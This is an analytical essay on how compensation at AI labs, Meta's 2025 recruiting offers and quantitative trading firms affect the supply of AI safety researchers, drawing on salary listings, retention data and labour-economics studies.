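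Pay at the labs has been rising for over a decade. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the increase from staff costs of about $345,000 per employee at DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, to packages of up to $500,000 for top people by 2017. Around 2023, top-level software engineers could get more than $700,000. These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Advertised salaries also seem to have risen. An earlier, undated Anthropic advertisement offered $315,000–$340,000 for work on training data and large-scale training, which is below the minimum in its 2026 alignment post.

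### Why a few researchers earn so much more

The pay packages that make news are far above these ranges. By mid-2025, some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year, according to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic in a one-sided talent war* (Nolan, 2025). They probably weren't twenty times as skilled as colleagues who earned $500,000, and the usual economic explanation for such pay gaps doesn't require them to be.

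In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen asked why a few performers earn enormous sums when others are nearly as good. One reason is that quantity can't easily replace quality, since hearing two average singers is no substitute for hearing one great one. The other is scale. A recording lets the best singer serve millions of listeners with little more effort than serving a thousand, so a slight advantage in talent can win most of the market.

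An AI researcher has one employer instead of millions of listeners, but a large training budget has much the same effect as a large audience. In simplified form:

> Value of a researcher's improvement = share of training cost saved × size of the training budget

If one researcher's ideas save 1% of the cost of training a model and another's save 1.5%, the better researcher is worth $100,000 more on a $20 million budget and $10 million more on a $2 billion budget, although neither person's ability has changed. Hiring two researchers who each save 1% may not save as much as hiring the better one, because they could come up with the same improvement.

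Researchers can capture more of the value of their work when their skills are scarce. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so most people with experience of those runs already work for them. Universities can't directly train more people with this experience. So a lab that wants someone who has already dealt with the failures of a very large run has to outbid another lab or wait while its own staff learn.

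Companies with large hardware budgets can afford such bids. A package of $300 million over four years costs $75 million a year, which is 0.75% of a $10 billion yearly budget for data centres. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* argues that high salaries are rational for companies building at this scale. Rising revenue has also made ordinary staff easier to afford. Anthropic's staff costs were more than twice its revenue in 2023 but only about 15% of it in the first nine months of 2026, as 杨 notes.

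This explains why a company could be willing to pay a huge sum, but it doesn't show whether any particular recruit was worth it. Dozens or hundreds of people contribute to a large model, and outsiders can't observe how much any one of them improved it. An employer might also make the same offer to weaken a competitor or to calm investors who fear it has fallen behind, even if the recruit isn't exceptionally productive.

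Safety researchers benefit only partly from companies' willingness to pay more for work that makes their products more valuable. A method that makes a model more reliable can improve every copy a company sells, so it can be worth as much commercially as cheaper training. A test that reveals a rare but catastrophic danger mostly protects people who aren't the company's customers, so the company has less financial reason to compete to hire the person who invents it, however important the work is.

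### Meta's offers in 2025

Competition for a few researchers was already intense before Meta began competing for them on a new scale. OpenAI had reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and extra equity of $20 million or more, to keep people from joining Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever (Nolan, June 2025).

In July, Meta began recruiting for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, it offered packages worth as much as $300 million over four years. The largest, at $75 million a year, is almost 60 times Anthropic's average staff cost. Much of the money was in cash or other forms that recruits could spend quickly. Some of it replaced equity that they would forfeit by leaving another company, so that part isn't really a rise.

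It is well established that Meta hired Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, and Ruoming Pang, who had overseen AI models at Apple. Their pay is much less certain, because Meta hasn't published the contracts and the figures come from press reports about individual offers, mostly in The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg. Apple chose not to match Pang's package, which Bloomberg put at hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, more than any Apple leader except the chief executive was earning.

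The largest reported figure is also the most doubtful. The Wall Street Journal wrote that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, had turned down a package from Meta that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion. Meta disputed that description. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later, but the offer he rejected is poor evidence of what he eventually accepted.

Other companies responded to Meta's campaign with offers of their own. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* collects press reports that OpenAI gave staff more stock than its competitors did, let new employees' equity vest faster and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. Faster vesting makes an offer more attractive to someone who might not stay long, but it also gives them less to lose by leaving. The $1.5 million maximum is lower than the bonuses reported before Meta's campaign, so the bonuses alone don't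 show that pay escalated, though OpenAI may have given them to many more people.

Elon Musk's xAI hired more than a dozen of Meta's researchers and engineers. Musk called Meta's offers "insane" and promised that xAI's equity had more room to grow. In September 2026, according to Kabir, a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth over $1 billion left after a year. Unless the terms were very unusual, that person would have collected only part of the total. A very large package therefore can't guarantee a long stay, but one departure doesn't show that Meta's recruiting campaign failed.

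There is no good comparison of retention before and after Meta's campaign. Nolan reports figures that the investment firm SignalFire published shortly before the campaign. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired in the previous two years, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way.

SignalFire's retention figures are useful, but they favour companies that have hired quickly, because recent hires have had little time to leave. Pay could explain some of Anthropic's lead, as could its culture or its interest in safety. When a private company's value is rising fast, an employee who leaves gives up unvested shares that may be worth far more than when they were granted.

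The recruits named in these reports were known mainly for building more capable models, so Meta's campaign probably directly removed few people from safety research. It could still affect safety research if it raised what a talented graduate expects to earn elsewhere.

### Safety and other research inside one lab

The pay gap between sectors mostly moves safety researchers from one employer to another, although when someone leaves a government institute for a lab, the institute loses a tester who was independent of the companies. A pay gap between safety and other research within a lab could do more damage, because changing teams is easier than changing employers, and a safety researcher who moved to a better-paid team would leave safety research.

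Anthropic's job advertisements are the best available evidence on that gap. In the table, pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model, and post-training is the later work that shapes its behaviour. Reinforcement learning environments are simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error.

| Post at Anthropic | Main work | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Science | Safety | $350,000–$500,000 |
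| Frontier Red Team, emerging risks | Safety | $350,000–$850,000 |
| Post-training | Mixed | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Pretraining | Capabilities | $350,000–$850,000 |
| Universes | Reinforcement learning environments | $500,000–$850,000 |

Anthropic's listing for *Research Engineer, Pretraining* has the same minimum pay as its alignment listing, but the maximum is 70% higher. The pay range for *Research Engineer, Universes* starts where the alignment range ends. Taken alone, these three listings suggest that Anthropic pays more for making models capable than for making them safe, especially at senior levels.

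That reading is much weaker once the other two roles are included, because the salaries then don't divide neatly into safety and everything else. The Frontier Red Team studies dangerous abilities in new models, and its research scientist role has the same salary range as the pretraining role. The post-training role, which appears on the job board of the venture capital firm Index Ventures, combines safety with improving Anthropic's products and has the same range as the alignment role.

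Seniority could explain much of the variation. The pretraining advertisement lists a master's degree or PhD among its qualifications, whereas the alignment one says that formal credentials aren't necessary. A team that advertises one post for both newcomers and senior specialists will show a wider pay range, even if it pays people at each level the same as another team would.

Several of the copies are also undated, which matters because Anthropic changes its salary ranges. A job site's June copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) showed a single salary of $350,000. Anthropic may have lowered the maximum, or the site may have copied only one end of the range.

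None of the advertisements gives the value of the equity, which is where pay could differ most. A lab could pay two researchers the same salary and give one of them three times as many shares. The identical minimum salaries suggest that someone near the start of their career needn't accept a lower salary to work on alignment rather than pretraining at Anthropic. It is unclear whether senior researchers would earn less in alignment, because the labs don't publish total pay for people at the same level who joined at the same time.

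## How trading firms compete for the same people

Quant firms can match frontier labs on pay, and sometimes beat them. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war* reports that recruiters put first-year packages for machine learning PhDs at $450,000–$650,000. In *Pay for electronic trading graduates is soaring*, McMurray (2026) quotes anonymous sources who say the trading firm Hudson River Trading offered returning interns about $1 million. How much this reduces safety research capacity depends on who takes the jobs and what they would have done otherwise.

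### What a quant researcher does

A quant researcher looks for patterns in data that predict how prices will move. The researcher might start with the idea that satellite images of car parks predict a retailer's sales, turn the images into a daily number for each retailer, and test whether that number would have predicted past share prices. If so, the researcher estimates the cost of trading on it, combines it with other predictors and tries it in live markets. Much of the work is dull, and Davies writes in *Morning Coffee* that a surprising proportion of it has always been checking datasets for the dates of bank holidays.

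The patterns are usually faint. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 independent trades, each of which wins or loses $1, and its model is right 51% of the time. The expected profit is $200 with a standard deviation of $100, so the firm would still lose money about one time in forty. A cost of 3 cents per trade would turn that profit into an expected loss of $100. Chance also produces false patterns. If a researcher tests 1,000 worthless ideas with a 5% false positive rate, about 50 will appear to work.

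Machine learning researchers also run many experiments and can mistake noise for progress, so a quant's statistical caution carries over. An August 2025 Bloomberg article, which Advisor Perspectives republished, says quants are used to very large, messy datasets and know how to make algorithms respond quickly, which labs need because users dislike waiting for a chatbot. Quants also use PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and some trading firms train their own language models, according to McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*.

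Knowledge of exchanges and trading costs is much less useful at a lab than at a trading firm. The problems also differ, because a profitable pattern tends to disappear once competitors find it, whereas nobody changes a language to defeat a model that translates it perfectly, as Alex Davies of Jump Trading points out.

The largest difference between trading and safety research is probably how people know whether they have succeeded. A quant's ideas eventually make or lose money, while someone studying whether a model would deceive its developers first has to work out what to measure. A good quant would therefore probably adapt faster to running experiments and building tests than to the more conceptual parts of alignment.

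### How internships secure students early

Many graduates reach quant firms through a summer internship, and the firms fill those places long in advance. *10周薪资5万美元，录取率不足1%*, 赵's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says some students already had offers for summer 2027 a month into the 2026–27 academic year. Some firms open applications while the current interns are still at work. The internships last about ten weeks and pay around $50,000.

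红星新闻's *硅谷与华尔街争抢20多岁数学天才* (2026) reports that the trading firm Optiver draws about 70% of its graduate hires from its interns and plans to fill all its junior posts that way. A recruiter quoted in the article said the head of a profitable trading desk might offer a strong intern $700,000 to return and so keep them off the open market.

A student on a four-year degree can accept an internship at a trading firm early in the third year, do it the following summer, and begin the final year with a job offer. If that student first hears about safety research in the final year, pursuing it means turning down a highly paid job, usually for something much less certain.

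Trading firms don't need students to be interested in finance already. In *This is what you need on your CV*, McMurray examined the profiles of 159 current and future interns at the trading firm Jane Street. They came from 49 universities, and the firm's advertisements don't ask for financial knowledge or a particular degree. Some firms look for candidates at chess and poker tournaments. Citadel Securities, OpenAI and the investment firm Sequoia are sponsoring the same contest, in which students program a poker bot.

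At leading American universities, many students apply to selective quant clubs in their first term. An interviewer who spoke to 212 bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers concluded that status and a feeling of unlimited choice attract top graduates before salary does (Fortune, 2025). Banks and consultancies dominated careers fairs at Oxford, while governments and charities were an afterthought. Quants may not want the same things as bankers, but a safety nonprofit that can't afford a campus recruiting team is at the same disadvantage against trading firms as against banks.

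The number of applicants overstates how dominant quant firms are. Citadel Securities took 210 interns from 115,000 applicants in 2026 (DiLeonardo, 2026, *210 interns. 115,000 applicants*). One student can apply to a dozen firms, and nearly all of the 115,000 had to do something else that summer. The 210 places are a better guide to how many people the firm diverts from other work.

Firms also recruit people further along in their training or careers. The hedge fund Balyasny has started a fellowship that places junior and mid-level AI staff with its trading teams for three months at a time, according to *Balyasny's new AI fellowship program could get you a job* (McMurray, 2026). Hedgeweek reports that Qube Research & Technologies sponsors more than 70 PhD students and postdocs, and that G-Research supports 43 PhD students at eight British universities.

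Trading firms sponsor some PhD students without expecting their research to be useful in finance. This may give firms an early chance to recruit the students, but it could also increase the pool of potential safety researchers if it pays for doctorates that wouldn't otherwise happen.

### Why finance pays more

Well before trading firms competed with AI labs, economists were studying whether finance draws talent from other sectors. Philippon and Reshef (2012), in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry*, compared the pay of American finance workers with that of equally educated workers in other industries from 1909 to 2006. The two groups earned the same until 1990, but by 2006 finance paid 50% more. About half of the increase could be compensation for riskier earnings. Their 2009 draft, *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Financial Industry*, estimated that 30–50% of the recent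 pay gap between finance and the rest of the private sector came from rents, meaning pay beyond what an employer would need to offer to get someone with the same skills.

Some of the finance wage premium could be a reward for talent, since people with the same education can differ in ability. Célérier and Vallée (2015), in *Returns to Talent and the Finance Wage Premium*, tested this in France, where a national examination decides who enters which engineering school. They sorted the schools into ten groups by selectivity and matched the groups to pay surveys from 1983 to 2011, each covering about 30,800 engineers.

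Finance paid these engineers 25% more on average, and the premium grew with the selectivity of their school. Each step up through the ten selectivity groups was associated with 6.5% higher pay in finance and 2% higher pay elsewhere. Compounded over all nine steps, graduates of the top group would earn about 76% more than graduates of the bottom group in finance, and 20% more in other industries. Once Célérier and Vallée accounted for how much more finance rewards talent, the premium fell from 25% to 2.4% and was no longer statistically significant.

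Célérier and Vallée also compared people from the same school, because selective schools might teach finance better or have more alumni in banks. They used age at graduation as a second measure of talent, since weaker students often repeat a year before the examination. The reward for talent was again three times as high in finance, and higher still for graduates working abroad, where alumni networks should matter less.

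Swedish evidence suggests otherwise. *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* (Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, 2018) used administrative records that include measures of cognitive and non-cognitive ability. It found that finance pay rose sharply, but the talent of finance workers didn't improve, either on average or at the top. Changes in the reward for talent couldn't explain finance's pay premium either. The paper concluded that finance workers were collecting growing rents and that worries about a brain drain were exaggerated.

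The French study shows that the most able engineers have the most to gain from finance, while the Swedish one suggests that finance hasn't attracted a growing share of the most able people. Both can be true if enough talented people prefer other work. Neither study is good evidence about quant firms, though, because bank employees greatly outnumber quants. A few hundred exceptional mathematicians could move into trading every year without noticeably changing the average ability of people in finance.

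### Whether finance takes the best scientists

*Innovating in Science and Engineering or "Cashing In" on Wall Street* (Shu, 2016) used records of MIT graduates, who are much closer to the people quant firms want. Among 13,167 science and engineering graduates from 1994–2008, those with grades one standard deviation higher later received 40% more patents on average.

Shu then looked at what the classes of 2006–2008 did first after graduating. Of the 1,411 science and engineering graduates whose plans were known, 8.8% went into finance. Graduates with grades one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points less likely to do so, a difference equal to 44% of the average rate. The pattern was about as strong for trading, hedge funds and quantitative analysis as for investment banking.

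Shu's study is good evidence that finance wasn't taking the best of MIT's new graduates, but not that the best preferred technology companies. It found no significant difference in how grades related to entering finance and to taking a job in a science or engineering industry. Students with the highest grades mostly went to graduate school, and quant firms and technology companies were apparently hiring academically similar people from the rest.

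Among MIT graduates, those in mathematics were the most likely to go into finance, at 24.5%. Shu checked whether the pattern held for exceptional mathematicians by tracing 462 top scorers in the Putnam Competition, a difficult annual contest for North American undergraduates. In the 2006–2008 cohorts, 10.2% of top scorers took a first job in finance, less than half the rate for MIT mathematics graduates. The Putnam Fellows, the five best each year, were less likely than other top scorers to have ever worked in finance.

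The 2008 financial crisis tested how students respond when finance jobs disappear. About 3–4% of students then in their first year changed their choice of major in response, and those who switched had below-average academic records on entry. Students further into their degrees didn't switch. An earlier draft, *Are the "Best and Brightest" Going into Finance* (Shu, 2014), found that the lost jobs were mostly less quantitative, so the crisis shows little about what students would do if quant firms stopped hiring.

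Shu's results are also old. The graduates who started a PhD in 2006–2008 were only just finishing when Shu checked their careers in 2014. By then, under 5% of those who had begun in science and engineering had moved to finance, but quant firms now compete directly for people finishing machine learning PhDs. Patents are also a poor measure of the ability to do safety research, since much of that research produces papers or open software. The findings weaken the claim that finance always takes the best scientists, but they don't rule out that it takes many of the best machine learning researchers today.

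### Moves between trading firms and labs

Labs have recruited openly from trading firms. In June 2025, Anthropic hosted about 150 quant researchers at a rooftop bar in Manhattan, where former hedge fund quants encouraged them to apply. It planned a similar event in London that August. According to a Bloomberg article in Advisor Perspectives, Aron Thomas and Charles Guo had left Jane Street for Anthropic that year. Guo said that AI would change a great deal and that "it seemed pretty important to be involved".

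Anthropic said that quants' skills overlap with those needed for "safer and more capable AI systems", a description that covers nearly all of its work. Agustin Lebron, a former Jane Street trader, suspected that many recruits would instead find ways to sell things through advertisements. Neither statement shows how many quants joined safety teams.

By 2026 people were moving both ways between trading firms and AI labs. According to Hedgeweek, several employees had left Hudson River Trading for OpenAI and researchers had left Two Sigma for Anthropic, while former Google DeepMind scientists had joined Jump Trading and Citadel Securities. In September the hedge fund Citadel extended its search for quants to AI labs (Hedgeweek, *Citadel targets AI researchers in quant team expansion push*). In November Hudson River Trading hired an engineer from OpenAI (Hedgeweek, *Hudson River Trading hires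 former D.E. Shaw researcher from OpenAI*).

These cases show that people can move easily between the two sectors, but not which sector is gaining talent overall. Journalists report the moves that firms or employees make public, and they give more attention to senior researchers than to recent graduates. McMurray reports in *A junior partner at electronic trading firm G-Research left* that Iain Dunning, who runs AI at Hudson River Trading, said labs had become less of a threat because they had "become big tech". Dunning recruits for a firm that competes with the labs, so his comment is weak evidence of what researchers think.

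### Non-competes and paid leave

Many quants can't move freely between trading firms because non-compete agreements bar them from working for a competitor for a set time after leaving. The delay is meant to let trading methods go out of date before a rival can use them. The former employer may pay the person's salary during this period, which is often called garden leave. A quant with a $300,000 salary and a $500,000 bonus would lose $500,000 over a year of leave if they receive only salary.

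Moving to an AI lab is easier because trading firms' non-competes generally don't cover AI companies, which don't compete directly with them, and because California, where most large labs are based, largely prohibits such agreements. Non-competes therefore slow moves within finance and make labs more attractive by comparison. Johnny Ho, a former quant who co-founded the AI company Perplexity, argued in the Bloomberg article that Wall Street had hurt itself by using them.

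This could change if labs sell more products to financial firms, because a trading firm could then argue that a lab is a competitor. A safety nonprofit is very unlikely to count as a competitor. Someone on paid leave could use the time to try safety research if their contract allowed it.

### Trading firms as AI employers

The largest trading firms, which used to offer machine learning researchers more money but less interesting equipment, have now bought or rented huge numbers of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. XTX Markets reports having over 25,000, up from 20,000 in 2024, and Jane Street advertises "tens of thousands". Jane Street also has cloud computing contracts with CoreWeave and Crusoe worth a reported $19 billion in total, according to McMurray. Jump Trading and Qube Research & Technologies have data centres for their own use (Butcher, 2026, *Millennium & Point72 adding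 data centre expertise*).

The GPU counts come from firms' own websites and job advertisements, where a large number helps with recruiting. Totals that mix old and new chips are also hard to compare with a lab's. Even so, these firms clearly have far more computing power than a university department. A machine learning researcher who leaves academia for better equipment can now get it at a trading firm.

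The computing power that trading firms offer is less helpful to someone who wants to do safety research. The firms train models to predict markets and usually keep the results secret, whereas a safety researcher may need access to a frontier model and permission to publish. Computing power should therefore draw people mainly from general machine learning, and from safety only if they were undecided between the two.

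Jane Street has also invested in Anthropic, according to eFinancialCareers' *Jane Street's AI jobs have more going for them than $300k salaries*. It therefore benefits when Anthropic does well, even though the two compete for staff. But investing in Anthropic isn't the same as funding safety research, because Anthropic spends its capital across the whole company and receives nothing when an investor buys existing shares from someone else.

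### How many safety researchers finance costs

A trading firm's new recruit reduces safety research capacity only if that person would otherwise have done safety research. The table gives rough estimates for four alternatives. The third assumes that recruits would have joined safety teams in the same proportion as employees at four labs, where 373 of more than 11,000 work on safety.

| What 100 quant recruits would otherwise have done | Safety researchers lost |
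|---|---|
| Taken safety posts that nobody else could fill | 100 |
| Taken safety posts that other applicants then fill | 0, though the replacements may be weaker |
| Joined frontier labs in any role | About 3 |
| Joined big tech product teams | Close to 0 |

The estimate for labs is probably too low for researchers, because the 11,000 include all staff. But most people weighing a quant firm against a lab are presumably considering lab jobs that make models more capable or turn them into products. Counting everyone who chooses the quant firm as a lost safety researcher would greatly exaggerate the loss to safety research.

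However, even a small share could matter to a small field. If ten firms each hired 200 technical graduates a year, and 1% of those graduates would otherwise have become safety researchers, the field would lose 20 potential researchers a year. The technical safety field has been gaining only about 100 people a year. The true share could be 1% or a tenth of that, but it is unknown and cannot be determined from the finance studies.

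Safety research loses less when trading firms hire junior people, because they are easier to replace. MATS, the mentorship programme, turns away more than nine in ten applicants, so if one accepted applicant chooses Jane Street, another can take their place. The field then loses only the difference between what the two would have contributed, which could still be large if the person who left was exceptional. An experienced researcher who could have supervised others is harder to replace.

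Quant firms can also affect AI safety without hiring safety researchers. When they raise their offers, labs have to pay more to compete, and nonprofits fall further behind both. But each researcher who joins a quant firm instead of a lab's capabilities team slightly slows the development of more powerful models. For someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly, this is a small benefit, because the lab will usually hire somebody else.

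Donations could offset some of the loss. Some people take highly paid jobs to give much of their income away, which is called earning to give. A safety nonprofit can employ a researcher for about $250,000 a year including overheads, so a quant who would have been a safety researcher would need to give about that much each year to fund a replacement. Among recruits who would have joined a lab in any role, the loss is about 3.4 safety researchers per 100. Replacing them would cost $850,000 a year, or $8,500 per recruit, which is under 3% of a $300,000 salary.

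The case for working in trading and donating to safety research assumes that the donations can buy research as good as the donor would have done, which is doubtful where experienced supervisors are scarce. It also assumes that people will donate steadily for years. Colleagues with expensive habits could weaken a graduate's intention to donate, and a bad year in trading could cut the bonus they planned to donate from. Donations from finance are most useful to safety groups that have good applicants but lack the money to fund them.

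Some quants will enter safety research later. Shu found that 61% of the MIT graduates who started in finance were still there in 2014, so about four in ten had left within eight years, though this counts moves to any kind of work. When someone spends five years in trading before joining a safety group, the field loses five years of their research, and they arrive without much experience of its problems. They may also be a better engineer by then, with enough savings to accept a nonprofit's salary.

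## What researchers weigh besides pay

Workers sometimes accept lower pay for a job with features they value, or receive higher pay for one with features they dislike. Economists call this difference in pay a compensating differential. If machine learning researchers would give up a lot of pay to work on safety, nonprofits and government institutes could hire them for much less than labs offer. Nobody appears to have measured how much they would give up, but economists have studied a similar trade between pay and the freedom to publish.

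### The price of freedom to publish

Comparing the salaries of different scientists gives a misleading picture of how freedom affects pay, because the most able scientists tend to get more of both. Jobs with more freedom can therefore appear to pay more even if every scientist would earn less in one. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) avoided this problem by comparing several offers made to the same person. Since that person's ability is the same across offers, it can't explain differences in salary between them.

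Suppose an able scientist has two offers of $140,000 from firms that allow publishing and one of $150,000 from a firm that doesn't. A weaker scientist has one offer of $90,000 with publishing and two of $100,000 without. Across all six offers, the jobs with publishing pay about $6,700 more on average. But each scientist would earn $10,000 less in one, and that is the price of publishing. Stern's method finds it by giving each scientist their own baseline, called a fixed effect:

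> Salary offered = scientist's baseline + price of openness × employer's openness + other differences

Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoc. According to *Scientific workforce*, an MIT lecture on the study (Williams, 2015), 66 of them had more than one job offer, for a total of 164 offers. Stern measured openness by whether the employer permitted publication, how strongly it encouraged it, and whether the scientist could continue their postdoctoral research. More open employers offered the same person lower pay. This held among nonacademic jobs alone, so it didn't simply reflect low pay at universities. Without the fixed effects, more open employers appeared to offer higher pay, as in the invented example.

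The estimate may understate how much scientists value openness. Williams explains that openness can make a firm's research more productive, and the firm may share some of the gain with its staff. If openness is worth $20,000 to a scientist who also receives $8,000 of that gain, the open offer will be only $12,000 lower than a closed one. The estimate may also overstate the value of openness, because publishing can lead to a better-paid job later, and scientists may accept part of the pay cut for that reason.

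Sixty-six biologists are a small sample, and the method assumes that open employers don't differ in other ways that matter, such as shorter hours. Stern checked some other assumptions and found that accepted and rejected offers looked similar, as did people with one offer and people with several.

Economists have since used Stern's result to explain why universities do so much early-stage research. In a model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, which Williams also describes, academics choose their own projects and earn a basic wage. A company can direct its scientists to more profitable projects, but has to pay them extra for the chance that they will dislike the work. If the basic wage is $150,000, scientists need another $100,000 to do work they dislike, and there is a 50% chance they will dislike it, the company must pay $200,000. A safety nonprofit that lets people choose their own projects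 may also be able to pay less, but only to people who care about choosing.

### Not everyone would pay to publish

Many scientists don't care much about publishing. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial jobs that differed only in their publishing rules. The difference between a person's answers shows how much salary that person would trade for being able to publish, so the method measures variation between people as well as the average. In *The Price of Silence*, their early summary of the work, these amounts varied widely, and some scientists seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

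Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, studied more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates. Over a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs would give up publishing without extra pay, while some candidates would refuse to give it up for almost any amount of money. Candidates wanted more pay in exchange for giving up publishing if they sought recognition from other scientists or wanted to contribute to society, and less if they cared more about money.

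Candidates who considered themselves very able, or who trained at top institutions, valued publishing more. But they cost more to hire even when they could publish, presumably because they expected better offers elsewhere. Similarly, the best safety researchers may care most about the mission and still be the hardest for a nonprofit to afford.

These differences allow secretive employers to hire without paying everyone extra. *A taste for science* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker "taste for science" and cared more about salary and resources than those who preferred academia. A quant firm can fill its posts with people who don't mind secrecy. A safety nonprofit can likewise hire people who care unusually strongly about AI risk, as long as there are enough of them.

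### What AI PhDs say they want

*Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) reports a survey of AI PhDs by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET emailed 2,325 people who had written AI dissertations at top-ranked US programmes, mostly between 2014 and 2018. Only 254 (11%) completed the survey, between November 2019 and January 2020.

Between 64% and 70% of respondents rated each of four job factors extremely important: opportunities for growth, colleagues and professional culture, interesting technical challenges, and the ability to pursue their research interests. About half said the same of salary, location and social impact. Access to computing power and data ranked near the bottom.

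Respondents also chose up to five factors that mattered most in their first job decision after the PhD. Among US citizens, 42% chose social impact and 41% chose salary. International graduates working in the United States chose salary more often, at 61%.

Only 34% of respondents were likely to consider working for a nonprofit, compared with 68% for a large company and 75% for a university. Respondents liked the social impact of nonprofit jobs but not the pay. Recruitment may be part of the problem, since fewer than one in five had ever heard from a recruiter about a nonprofit job.

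The sample contains too many academics, who made up 54% of respondents but only 34% of a comparable group whose careers CSET had traced through their CVs. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and the low ranking of computing power is probably out of date now that universities can't afford to train the most capable models. "Social impact" could mean improving cancer scans as easily as reducing the risks of advanced AI, so the answers don't show how many people wanted to work on safety.

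### Why stated preferences may not predict choices

A survey respondent can call salary, colleagues and social impact all extremely important, but someone choosing between two job offers may have to give up one of these. The CSET answers may reflect this difference. Social impact mattered more when respondents imagined an attractive job than when they recalled an actual decision. Location mattered more in the actual decision, where 63% chose it. Respondents may have wanted to sound public-spirited, or the jobs with the most social impact may not have been available to them.

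Preferences also change during training. Inside Higher Ed describes another study by Roach and Sauermann, in which 55% of PhD students remained interested in an academic career and 25% lost interest altogether. Changes in what the students wanted from a job explained the decline better than the job market did. Agarwal's *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future* describes a National Bureau of Economic Research study in which disruptions to American science also made young researchers reconsider academic careers, or even whether to stay in the United States.

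Still, stated preferences are informative. Roach and Sauermann (2024), in *Academia or Industry*, surveyed more than 3,000 doctoral students and contacted them again once they had full-time jobs. The students' earlier stated preferences, rather than their ability, explained who went into industry and who got a tenure-track post.

Roach and Sauermann's *Can technology startups hire talented early employees* followed 2,394 PhDs into their first industrial jobs and again found that earlier preferences predicted choices. People who joined startups earned about 17% less than those who joined other firms, and the difference was largest for the most able. But people who would accept 17% less for a job they prefer might not choose a nonprofit salary over a lab's full package, which could mean a pay cut of more than half.

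### Who stays at which lab

Job moves show what people chose, but not why. In SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), Anthropic had the highest retention of the large labs at 80%, but that was only two percentage points above Google DeepMind's.

Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) explains that these figures count people who were still at the company at the end of their second year. They are easy to misread as a share of everyone hired in the previous two years, which would favour a company with many new staff. The people counted joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so rapid hiring since then can't have inflated the result.

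The result is less relevant to Anthropic today. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has worked there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Non-competes may also partly explain DeepMind's figure. Nolan (2025) reports that some DeepMind researchers had non-competes of six to twelve months, which make leaving for a rival less attractive.

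SignalFire also found that engineers were nearly 11 times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the reverse, a larger imbalance than between OpenAI and Anthropic. If these ratios compare numbers of people, differences in lab size could explain much of the imbalance. For example, if one lab has 800 engineers, another has 100, and 2% of each group moves to the other lab, 16 people go one way and 2 go the other. The ratio is eight to one even though neither lab is more attractive. SignalFire's researchers expected some imbalance because Anthropic was "the hot new startup", but found its scale striking.

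*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from the data firm Zeki, which analyzed 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) doesn't update the earlier figures.

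A lab can have a high ratio of hires to departures because few people leave or because it hires very quickly. Zeki's growth rates can be used to roughly separate the two. Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew by 152% a year, so a group of 100 would have gained about 159 people and lost 7. At OpenAI, where growth was 97%, the same group would have gained 118 and lost 21. Departures were therefore about 4% of average headcount at Anthropic and 14% at OpenAI. These percentages are approximate because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025. But the gap is large, and fast hiring doesn't seem to fully explain Anthropic's lead.

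### Whether a reputation for safety helps Anthropic recruit

According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. The company's reputation very likely helped it recruit them. It is less clear that safety explains why thousands of others have joined since.

The best evidence that researchers will trade pay for other things they value in a job comes from Meta's 2025 recruiting campaign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers and said that employees were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*. Turning down more money to stay would fit the theory of compensating differentials, in which people accept lower pay for a job they prefer in other ways. However, Amodei had an obvious interest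 in describing staff as loyal, and those who stayed may not have earned less by doing so.

Anthropic was worth $183 billion when Fortune (2026) ran a cover story on it in December 2025, and closer to $1 trillion by late November 2026. Ignoring dilution from new shares, $250,000 of equity at the earlier valuation would have grown to almost $1.4 million. An employee who expected even part of that rise had a good financial reason to stay. Most of the rise came too late to affect SignalFire's 2025 figures, although employees may have been expecting it.

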